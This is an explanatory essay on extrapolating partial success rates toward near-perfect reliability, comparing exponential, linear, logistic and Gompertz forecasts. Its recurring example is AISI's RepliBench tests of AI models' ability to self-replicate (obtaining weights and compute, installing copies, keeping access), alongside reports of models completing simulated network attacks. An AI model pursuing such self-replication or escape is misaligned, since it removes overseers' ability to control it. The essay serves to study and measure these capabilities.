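# From 60 percent to near-complete success: extrapolating partial progress in AI and other technologies

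## What a 60 percent success rate leaves open

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems for skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet unaided, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best system of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on eleven of these tests. By summer 2025, two systems were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time.

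AISI does not say how long it might take to get from 60 to 99 percent, and it asks people not to read its findings as a forecast. The same question arises for any technology that works only part of the time, such as cars that finish most of a course or programs that fix most of the bugs they get. A forecaster must use a few scores from different dates to estimate when, if ever, the system will succeed nearly always. Near-complete success here means a success rate of 95 percent or more, but a system at 60 percent needs very different amounts of improvement to reach 95, 99 and 99.9 percent.

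### Two intuitions about the remaining 40 points

The simplest reason to think that most of the work is done at a 60 percent success rate is that only 40 percentage points remain. This assumes that each point takes about as much effort as any other.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a bolder version of the argument. One of his favourite illustrations, as Fortune reported, is the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take 15 years. After seven years scientists had finished 1 percent of it and critics called the goal impossible, but a quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 percent to more than 100 percent in seven more years. At that rate, a project at 60 percent is less than one doubling from completion. Kurzweil's version assumes that the doubling continues until the end and that the remaining work resembles the finished work. The second assumption is plausible for reading DNA,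 where a laboratory can treat the next stretch much like the last one. It is much less plausible for a test on which a system scores 60 percent, because the remaining tasks are the ones it got wrong.

The opposite intuition is that the last part is the hardest. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described such work as a "march of nines" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9 percent. Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team gained two or three nines in about five years.

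Karpathy's rule assumes that effort depends on the ratio by which failures shrink, so each nine takes the same amount of work. The gain in success rate gets smaller each time, with the first nine adding 90 percentage points, the second 9 and the third 0.9. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, agrees on his blog The Technium that the next nine takes as much effort as the last, but adds that nobody reaches it by doing more of the same. Raising a service's uptime from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, for example, takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and a new company organisation. "Extrapolation doesn't work," he concludes. Karpathy's rule still allows a forecast based on how long the previous nine took, but if Kelly is right, the pace of past improvement is a poor guide to the next step.

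Karpathy also limited his claim, telling Patel that the long gap between demonstration and product occurs mainly where failures have very serious consequences, and that many tasks and jobs may not be like that. The second intuition therefore depends on the unstated premise that users need near-perfect reliability.

### What a score is

A success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that a system completes correctly, and the two shares can differ a great deal. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, got through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). That is 60 percent of the attempts at a single task. (Ten attempts are also very few. A system whose true rate was 35 percent, or 80, could plausibly have produced the same six successes.)

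Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The highest score anyone can reach on a benchmark, called its ceiling, may be below 100 percent. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95 percent.

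Saturation sets in when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. On SWE-bench, for example, the best score rose from about 2 percent at its launch in late 2023 to 93.9 percent with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI. Some researchers use a fixed threshold for saturation, such as the 90 percent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use a statistical test instead. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. If R is the result, their saturation index is e to the power of −R², which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, nearly half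 of the 60 benchmarks they examined showed saturation.

The index can be as high for five models bunched around 60 percent as for five bunched around 97. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "stagnation," for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but still short of the ceiling. They add that a new kind of model may restart progress on a stagnant benchmark. They concede that in practice it is often hard to tell whether models have stagnated or are near the ceiling, because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rare.

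### Odds and log-odds

Percentage points are an awkward unit near either end of the scale. Going from 50 to 59 percent removes less than a fifth of the failures, while going from 90 to 99 percent, also a nine-point gain, removes nine tenths of them. Statisticians avoid this problem by using odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds are 1 at a 50 percent success rate, 1.5 at 60 percent (60 successes for every 40 failures), and 99 at 99 percent.

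Odds are asymmetric, because success rates below 50 percent give odds between 0 and 1, while rates above 50 percent give odds from 1 upward without limit. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds corrects this. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 50 percent gives 0, rates of 5 and 95 percent give about −2.94 and 2.94, and each doubling of the odds always adds about 0.69. The scale has no end in either direction, so a system can always move further along it without reaching 100 percent.

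| Success rate | Odds (successes per failure) | Log-odds | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 | 950 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 400 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 1 |

On the log-odds scale, the distance from 5 to 60 percent is 3.35 units and the distance from 60 to 99 percent is 4.19. The second step is a quarter longer, even though it covers only 39 percentage points and the first covers 55. This comparison depends on the target. Going from 60 to 95 percent takes only 2.54 units, while going from 60 to 99.9 percent takes 6.50, nearly twice the distance from 5 to 60 percent.

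The comparison is just as sensitive to the starting point. AISI gives the early score as "less than 5%". If the true figure was 1 percent, the log-odds started at −4.60 and had risen by 5 units when the systems reached 60 percent. The remaining step to 99 percent would then be shorter than the first. Log-odds magnify small differences at the bottom of the scale as much as at the top, and researchers usually know low scores least precisely.

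There is some evidence that log-odds are a natural scale for comparing AI systems' scores, not just a convenient one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them and tried 84 combinations of scales and methods for recovering the hidden ones. Of the methods that could fill every gap in the table, the best used log-odds and had a median error of 4.6 points. A forecaster also needs to know whether systems move along this scale at a steady speed from one year to the next, which the result does not establish.

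### The shapes of growth

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes an exponential trend, meaning growth by a constant factor in each equal period. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models beat that trend. Task length can keep doubling because it has no practical upper limit, but a success rate of 60 percent cannot double because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

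Growth toward a ceiling must eventually slow down. An S-curve is any curve that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens. The total number of people who have caught an infection during an epidemic usually follows one. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, falls on the day with the most new cases.

The logistic curve is the S-curve that forecasters use most often. When its ceiling is 100 percent, the log-odds of success rise linearly over time. A system that starts at 50 percent and gains one unit of log-odds a year will score 73 percent after one year, 88 after two, 95 after three and 98 after four. Its yearly gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3, even though its log-odds rise at a constant rate.

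A logistic curve rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 percent, a system at 60 percent success has only just passed that point and is still improving at 96 percent of the maximum rate. That falls to 36 percent of the maximum rate at 90 percent success, and to about 4 percent at 99 percent success. A 60 percent success rate is confusing partly because progress still looks about as fast as it ever has, while most of the slowdown is yet to come.

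### Why 90 and 99 percent differ tenfold

Raising an AI system's success rate from 90 to 99 percent leaves people with a tenth as many failures to deal with, although the two scores look close on a chart. Each further nine cuts the failures tenfold again. If an office gives the system 1,000 invoices a week, staff have to find and correct 100 faulty ones at 90 percent success and 10 at 99 percent. If each correction takes half an hour, the work takes 50 hours a week instead of 5, which is roughly the difference between having to employ someone for the job and not.

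Measured in nines, the move from 5 to 60 percent was modest. It cut failures from 950 in a thousand to 400, a little over a third of a nine. Getting from 60 to 99 percent means cutting them from 400 to 10, or 1.6 nines. If Karpathy's rule of constant work per nine applied to scores this low, the remaining work would be more than four times the work so far. In log-odds, the remaining distance is only a quarter longer than the distance covered, and in percentage points it is shorter, at 39 points compared with 55. Above 90 percent success, nines and log-odds give almost the same results, since each further nine adds 2.3 to 2.4 units of log-odds. The two measures diverge at lower success rates, so a forecaster who starts from 60 percent has to choose between them.

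### Five questions that decide the distance

Forecasts depend heavily on which curve the scores follow, and researchers choose that curve in different ways. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) assumes an S-curve from the outset. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes one, but as a smooth approximation of a simpler idea, that scores rise in line with a model's capability unless a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* instead fits three shapes to the best scores on each benchmark (a logistic curve, a straight line, and a Gompertz curve, which is an S-curve that takes longer to flatten than it took to rise) and keeps whichever fits best after a penalty for extra parameters.

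The meaning of a 60 percent success rate also depends on whether it counts tasks or attempts, and whole jobs or pieces of them. AISI's self-replication tests cover pieces. AISI argues that a system that fails them probably cannot replicate on its own, but does not claim that a system that passes them all could. The systems it tested in 2025 were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones, copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A system could average 60 percent across such tests and still have a very low chance of completing the whole process.

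How much a given success rate is worth depends partly on whether failures can be caught. When software crashes on its first test, somebody notices at once and may only need to try again, but a plausible wrong figure in a set of accounts may go unnoticed.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often the hardest thing to find out in advance. If it is 95 percent, no system will reach 99, and one that scores 60 is closer to the limit than it appears. A system can also reach the top of a test while harder versions of the same work remain. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, Help Net Security reported, but it completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in only 3 of 10 attempts.

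A 60 percent success rate also leaves open the practical threshold, the rate above which using a system for a given purpose is worth its cost and risk. Ten percent may be enough for an advertising writer who asks for ten slogans and keeps the best one. For software that holds millions of people's Social Security numbers, one of the examples Karpathy gave Patel, even 99 percent could be several nines short.

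## Three curves through the same two scores

AISI's two figures, under 5 percent and over 60, come from 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, its benchmark for self-replication. The tests cover four steps: getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping access to it. Each model normally got ten attempts at each test, and AISI averaged the success rates across tests.

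The models worked in controlled environments, on simplified versions of the real tasks. To replicate outside these tests, a model would have to complete several of these actions in a row undetected, and AISI judged that the models of 2025 would probably fail. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. The scores could also understate the models' ability, because AISI often cannot train a model further for a test and does not always build custom software around it.

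The scores and dates are approximate. The arithmetic assumes that the success rate rose from exactly 5 percent to exactly 60 percent in 24 months, though early 2023 to summer 2025 is somewhat longer. If the rise took 29 months, every forecast from these two points should be about a fifth longer.

### Exponential, straight line and logistic

If the score rises exponentially, going from 5 to 60 percent in 24 months multiplies it by 12. The monthly growth rate is ln(12) / 24 = 0.104, so the score grows by about 11 percent a month and doubles every 6.7 months. Going from 60 to 99 percent multiplies it by only 1.65, which takes ln(1.65) / 0.104 = 4.8 months. The curve passes 100 percent three days later and reaches 208 percent a year after the 60 percent score. Since a score can't exceed 100 percent, the exponential must stop fitting within five months of the 60 percent score.

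On a straight line, the score gains 55 points in 24 months, or 2.29 points a month. The remaining 39 points to 99 percent take 39 / 2.29 = 17.0 months. The line also rises past 100 percent, but its more telling fault is that it reaches 99.9 percent only 12 days after 99 percent, even though that step requires removing nine tenths of the remaining failures.

The logistic curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

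where p is the success rate as a fraction, t is time in months, t₀ is the month in which the rate passes 50 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀). The left side is the log-odds, so k is the number of units of log-odds gained each month, and two scores are enough to find it:

- 5 percent has log-odds of −2.944 and 60 percent has 0.405, a gain of 3.350.
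- Dividing by 24 months gives k = 0.1396, or about 0.14 a month.
- The curve passed 50 percent 0.405 / 0.1396 = 2.9 months before it reached 60.
- 99 percent has log-odds of 4.595, so the remaining distance is 4.190, which takes 4.190 / 0.1396 = 30.0 months.

The same steps give 12.8 months to 90 percent and 46.6 months to 99.9.

Near the top, this curve adds nines at a steady pace. The failure rate is 1 − p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(t − t₀))). Once success is above about 90 percent, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the failure rate is close to exp(−k(t − t₀)), which shrinks by the same factor every month. A tenfold cut, which adds one nine, therefore takes ln(10) / k = 2.303 / 0.1396 = 16.5 months. (Without the approximation, going from 90 to 99 percent takes 17.2 months and going from 99 to 99.9 takes 16.6.) This is Karpathy's march of nines at a fairly optimistic pace. The curve gains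 3.6 nines in five years, while Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla had gained two or three in about that time.

### A slower S-curve

The logistic curve is symmetric, so it flattens as gradually as it took off. A Gompertz curve has its inflection point at 37 percent of the ceiling instead of 50 and flattens more slowly. Its formula is p = exp(−b·exp(−ct)), with b and c as constants, so ln(−ln p) changes linearly over time. It falls from 1.097 to −0.672 as the score goes from 5 to 60 percent, which gives c = 0.0737 a month. The forecast for 99 percent is then 53 months after the 60 percent score, almost two years later than the logistic forecast.

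| Curve | Score after 6 months | Score after 12 months | Months to 90% | Months to 99% | Months to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 112% | 208% | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Straight line | 74% | 88% | 13.1 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| Logistic | 78% | 89% | 12.8 | 30.0 | 46.6 |
| Gompertz | 72% | 81% | 21.4 | 53.3 | 84.6 |

Extrapolated from July 2025, the exponential reaches 99 percent in December 2025, the straight line in December 2026, the logistic in January 2028 and the Gompertz curve in December 2029. All four pass through both scores exactly, so the scores give no reason to prefer one.

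Waiting for one more score would not help much, because six months on, the last three curves are within six points of each other. AISI estimates the uncertainty of its averages by dividing the standard deviation of the success rates on individual tests by the square root of the number of tests. If that standard deviation were 30 points, 11 tests would give an uncertainty of 30 / √11, or about 9 points, though giving old and new models the same tests makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. The straight line and the logistic curve cross just above 90 percent, after a little over 13 months, and separate clearly only after that.

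The forecasts also depend on the early score. If the "less than 5 percent" was really 1 percent, the logistic forecast for 99 percent drops from 30 months to 20, while the straight-line forecast drops only from 17 months to 16. All of these forecasts assume a ceiling of 100 percent, and the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

### Fisher and Pry's substitution model

Forecasters plotted log-odds against time and extended the line long before anyone did it for AI. The usual reference is Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971), which is about new products displacing old ones. Fisher and Pry claimed that their model fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well".

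*Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) describes the method Fisher and Pry used. They divided the new product's market share, f, by the old product's share, 1 − f, and plotted the result on a logarithmic scale against the year. This is the same as plotting log-odds, so a share that follows a logistic curve gives a straight line. They summarised the speed of each substitution by its takeover time, the years the new product takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market, which equals 2·ln(9) / k.

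They had 17 cases. The takeover time was 10.5 years for basic oxygen furnaces replacing open-hearth furnaces in steelmaking, 20 for plastic replacing other materials in the hulls of pleasure boats, 43 for water-based replacing oil-based house paint and 58 for synthetic replacing natural rubber. When Fisher and Pry measured time in units of each case's own takeover time, they could plot all 17 around a single S-curve. The main outliers were the points for synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large wartime effort pushed the substitution along. (With k at 0.14 a month, the self-replication scores have a takeover time of about 31 months.)

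Peterka stresses that the model describes shares, not quantities. Total production of steel or soap fluctuates for many reasons, while the new product's share of it changes smoothly.

*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) reports that Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology has taken a few percent of the market, it will complete the substitution along a logistic curve. That is a bold assumption, but if it is right, a forecaster needs only two points on the curve and can have them very early.

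Marchetti and colleagues applied the method to about 300 cases of one energy source replacing another, and some of the results are impressive. In one test, they estimated curves for the world's energy supply using only data from 1900 to 1920. Fifty years later, after a depression and a world war, the forecast for natural gas was off by about 7 percent, even though gas had only a 2 percent share in the original data.

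Marchetti and colleagues had to modify the model for markets with more than two competitors, because no source of energy ever took the whole world market. Before an older fuel could finish displacing its predecessors, a newer one began displacing it, and shares peaked at 60 to 70 percent. A forecaster who saw a fuel at 60 percent and assumed that it would take the whole market would have been wrong almost immediately. Fisher and Pry's own list also included predictions, some of them risky. It had plastic reaching half of its market against metal in cars in 1981, ten years after their paper.

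The model is also harder to justify for test scores than for markets. Its equation can be written as df/dt = k·f·(1 − f), so growth depends both on the share the new product already has and on the share still open to it. Marchetti and colleagues offer two plausible reasons why a product's past success would lead to more success. Adoption may spread from person to person much like flu, or a growing industry may pay for its expansion out of its profits. It is much less obvious that passing one test helps an AI model pass the next, so a good fit to steel and detergents is weak evidence that a success rate will follow the same curve.

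Forecasters never settled on one S-curve for products either. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* (1987) compares Fisher and Pry's curve with the Gompertz curve and two others by how far their predictions miss the actual figures. It concludes that ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line through points, is inadequate for estimating these models.

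### When an exponential is right

A percentage can grow exponentially almost to 100 percent if it counts finished units of equally hard work. Suppose an archive is scanning a million similar pages and the total scanned doubles every year. When 60 percent of the pages are done, the rest will take ln(1 / 0.6) / ln(2) = 0.74 years, or about nine months. The last page is no harder to scan than the first, so the work does not slow down as the archive runs out of pages.

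Kurzweil's genome argument treats DNA like those pages. In the argument, as Fortune reported it, the project was 1 percent done after seven years and doubled every year from then on. Seven doublings would turn 1 percent into 128 percent, and about 6.6 are enough to reach 100 percent. The project started in 1990, so it would have been 1 percent done in 1997. Yearly doubling would then have given 2 percent in 1998, 8 percent in 2000 and 64 percent in 2003.

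The actual sequencing went much faster. According to *What was the ‘draft sequence’ of the Human Genome Project?*, a page on the educational genetics website yourgenome, the main centres went from 6 percent of the genome in 1998 to 90 percent less than two years later, doubling roughly every six months. If that rate was steady, the draft took less than four months to go from 60 percent to 90 percent.

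Kurzweil was therefore right that 1 percent after seven years was no reason to despair, but the steady yearly doubling he described does not match the record. The early figure was low largely because the project had hardly started sequencing in bulk. According to the Human Genome Project Information Archive, the project first built its tools, then began pilot studies of large-scale sequencing in 1996 and ramped up in 1998. A curve fitted to the years before 1996 would have measured the pace of preparation.

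People inside the project had a better basis for a forecast, because the pilots had shown them how large-scale sequencing went. In 1999 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reported that the consortium expected to have at least 90 percent of the genome in draft by spring 2000. By May 2000 the consortium had assembled 85 percent, according to the Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000).

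But these percentages refer to a working draft, which had gaps and ambiguities. In 2000, NHGRI described the project's ultimate goal as a sequence with no gaps and 99.99 percent accuracy. In May of that year, the consortium had 85 percent of the sequence in draft but only about 20 percent finished to that standard, and a forecaster could have charted either number.

The project declared success in 2003 with a little over 92 percent of the genome sequenced, which was as much as the technology of the time allowed, according to yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?*. The full sequence came out in 2022. Starting from Kurzweil's 1 percent in 1997, the first 91 points took about six years and the last 8 took nineteen. Exponential growth described progress well on the stretches of DNA that existing machines could read, but not on the harder remainder. The 40 percent of RepliBench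 attempts that a model fails are probably more like that remainder than like unscanned pages, since the model has already tried those tasks.

### Why steady nines need growing inputs

A logistic curve implies that each nine takes the same time, but time by itself does not improve an AI system. Developers improve it by adding inputs such as data, research or compute (the amount of calculation used to train it).

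Suppose that the failure rate falls as compute to the power −a, so that multiplying compute by some factor always cuts failures in the same proportion. If compute grows at a continuous rate g, it is proportional to exp(gt), and the failure rate is proportional to exp(−a·g·t). A nine requires this to fall to a tenth, which takes

t = ln(10) / (a·g).

For example, let compute grow fivefold a year, so that g = ln(5) = 1.609, and let a be 0.5, a purely hypothetical value. Developers must then quadruple compute to halve the failures, and each nine takes 2.303 / (0.5 × 1.609) = 2.9 years. Starting from a 60 percent success rate, 90 percent is 1.7 years away, 99 percent 4.6 years and 99.9 percent 7.4 years.

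The nines arrive at even intervals, but each requires more compute than the last. Cutting failures tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times the compute, which is a hundredfold when a is 0.5. At that value, going from 60 to 99 percent takes 1,600 times the starting compute, and reaching 99.9 percent takes 160,000 times. In Karpathy's account, by contrast, every nine takes the same amount of work. While spending was growing exponentially, an observer could not distinguish the two patterns using only a chart of success rates against dates.

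The difference becomes visible when growth slows. If compute only doubles each year, g falls to 0.693 and a nine takes 6.6 years instead of 2.9. If compute stops growing, g is zero and the next nine never comes. In an intermediate case, developers add the same amount of compute every year. If they add four times the starting amount annually, which is what fivefold growth adds in its first year, they reach 100 times the starting amount, and so their first nine, after about 25 years. The second nine needs 10,000 times the starting amount and takes another 2,475 years.

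The formula also gives the exponent that the logistic forecast from the AISI scores would require. Near the top of the curve, k corresponds to a·g. A k of 0.14 a month is about 1.67 a year, so with compute growing fivefold a year, a would have to be a little over 1, twice the exponent in the example. Failures would then have to fall at least in proportion to the growth in compute. If the true exponent were 0.5, reaching 99 percent would take 55 months instead of 30.

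Progress could continue for a while without more compute. AISI attributes past gains to compute, better algorithms, and more and better data, and more recently to scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and divides up its work. In one experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13 percent as much text processing to reach a 25 percent success rate. Gains like these could keep adding nines to the success rate after compute levels off, but only if people kept finding improvements that cut the remaining failures by a similar proportion each time.

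## Why benchmark scores rise in an S-shape, and why some stop below 100 percent

A test score can follow an S-curve even if passing one task doesn't help a model pass the next. This happens when ability rises steadily and most tasks are of middling difficulty. Suppose that ability is a single number, that every task has a difficulty on the same scale, and that a model solves exactly the tasks with difficulty below its ability. The score is then the share of tasks below that level. It rises slowly while models work through the few easy tasks, quickly through the many middling ones, and slowly again through the few very hard ones.

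### Steady ability and a bell curve of tasks

Let the difficulties follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure ability in years of progress, so that the best models gain one unit a year. The score is

p = Φ((a − m) / s)

where a is the ability reached, m is the average difficulty, s is the standard deviation of the difficulties, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If s is one year, the best models score 2 percent two years before they reach the average difficulty, and then 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent in the following years. The yearly gains are 14, 34, 34 and 14 points, although ability rises at the same speed throughout.

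A score of 60 percent means that ability is 0.25 standard deviations above the average difficulty. A score of 95 percent requires 1.64 standard deviations, and 99 percent requires 2.33. Subtracting 0.25 from either figure gives the remaining distance, which can be converted into years using the spread of difficulties.

| Standard deviation of difficulties | 60% to 90% | 60% to 95% | 60% to 99% | 60% to 99.9% |
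|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year of progress | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| One year | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Two years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |

If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, successive models go quickly from failing almost all of them to passing almost all of them. If the tasks range from trivial to very hard, the same series of models takes years to get from 60 to 99 percent.

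A forecaster can estimate the spread from the pace so far, since going from 5 to 60 percent takes 1.9 standard deviations. AISI's self-replication scores rose by that much in about 24 months, so the standard deviation would be 12.6 months of progress. On that estimate, scores would reach 99 percent 26 months after the 60 percent score, and 99.9 percent 36 months after it. The logistic curve gave 30 and 47 months.

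The two forecasts differ because they assume different numbers of extremely hard tasks. Scores follow a logistic curve if ability rises steadily and task difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve but has more tasks far from the middle. If difficulties follow a bell curve instead, each additional nine takes less improvement than the last. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes 1.04 standard deviations, and going from 99 to 99.9 takes only 0.76, whereas on Karpathy's rule each nine takes the same work. An ordinary benchmark has too few very hard tasks to show which assumption is right, since a set of 500 has only five in its hardest 1 percent.

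Real models also sometimes fail tasks that are easy for them and pass tasks that should be too hard. If this noise also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation n, the formula still holds with √(s² + n²) in place of s. When s and n are both one year, going from 60 to 99 percent takes 2.9 years instead of 2.1.

### When a fifth of the tasks are far harder

The difficulty of a benchmark's tasks may not follow a single bell curve. Suppose that four fifths of the tasks form one bell curve and the other fifth form a second, whose average task is six years of progress harder. Both curves have a standard deviation of one year. Such a benchmark might consist mostly of short programming exercises, plus some large projects. The table compares its scores over time with those of a benchmark that has only one bell curve. Both reach 60 percent at the same time.

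| Years before or after the 60% score | One bell curve | One fifth of tasks far harder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 before | 4% | 7% |
| 1 before | 23% | 30% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 after | 89% | 76% |
| 2 after | 99% | 80% |
| 4 after | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 6 after | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 7 after | over 99.9% | 99% |

The mixed set takes seven years, instead of two, to go from 60 to 99 percent. Ability rises at the same speed throughout, but the score stays near 80 percent for about two of those years because hardly any tasks are at the difficulty levels the models are then passing through. Someone watching only the score might conclude that AI progress had stopped. In the two years before the sets reach 60 percent, their score histories look alike.

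### Estimating ability and difficulty together

These calculations take the steady rise in ability for granted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, offers some evidence for it. They estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark from 1,324 published scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their equation is

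score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope reflects how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty, with a high slope meaning that they differ little.

A program searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. This works only because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer. The equation doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale, so the researchers set them by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

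The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. When the researchers then plotted capability against release date, the best models lay roughly on a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The task-difficulty explanation depends on this kind of steady rise, but the unit of capability itself comes from assuming an S-curve, so the line is not entirely independent evidence.

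Because capability has no upper limit, the researchers could extend their line, which reaches about 4.4 units by October 2028. A forecaster can put such a value back into the equation to get a score on a particular benchmark. In that equation, the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so going from 60 to 99 percent takes 4.19 / α units of capability. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope (α) of 4, that is 1.05 units, or 1.9 years at 0.55 units a year. The confidence interval for the yearly gain gives a range of 1.6 to 2.3 years.

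The uncertainty about the shape of the curve is larger. The researchers also tried a version in which the score rises with capability in a straight line and stops at 100 percent. It explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the S-curve, and the two were about equally good at predicting scores left out of the fit. If both versions were equally steep at 50 percent, the straight line would go from 60 to 99 percent in 8.5 months, while the S-curve with a slope of 4 would take 23. Separate fits would give them somewhat different slopes, so the real gap would probably be smaller. Most of the scores evidently provide little evidence about the last few points, which matter most here.

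The paper acknowledges its other assumptions. It gives each model a single capability for every kind of work, though Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and some did worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. It also assumes that every benchmark runs from 0 to 100 percent, though random guessing on questions with four options earns about 25 percent. The estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet, so a forecast for a new, hard test would predict progress that is too slow.

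The paper includes one back-test, a forecast made as if from an earlier date. Extending the line as it stood at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the capabilities of the following year's best models. The researchers attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they deliberately chose a date just before such models appeared. The small error is encouraging under those conditions, but this is one test over about a year, and it checked a forecast of capability, not of the date on which any benchmark would reach 99 percent.

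The speed of progress may have changed too. When the researchers allowed the trend line one change in speed, they found it in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. On the benchmark with a slope of 4, going from 60 to 99 percent would take 3.0 years at the old speed and 1.5 at the new one. This is weak evidence of a real acceleration at best, because the same method found accelerations in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

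### Faulty tests and wrong answer keys

Faulty items lower the maximum score on a benchmark. If correct answers are marked wrong on 10 percent of the items, a model that scores 60 percent has solved 60 / 90, or two thirds, of the valid items. Its log-odds of success are 0.69 on those items, compared with 0.41 on all items, so it is a little closer to the maximum than it seems.

The mistake grows as the model improves. When the model solves 99 percent of the sound items, its published score is 89.1 percent. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent would calculate log-odds of 2.10 instead of 4.60, and would conclude that progress had slowed sharply when it hadn't.

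SWE-bench Verified looked like such a case. OpenAI had built this set of 500 problems in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it selected the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported.

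Of these 138 problems, 59.4 percent had serious faults. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, all of which a model had struggled with. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, are faulty. If nobody could pass those and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent.

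Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9 percent is well above that, probably in part because models had seen some of the answers. SWE-bench problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI probed three models for such memories, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. The faults therefore lower scores while memorised answers raise them, so the same published score can come from very different mixtures of the two.

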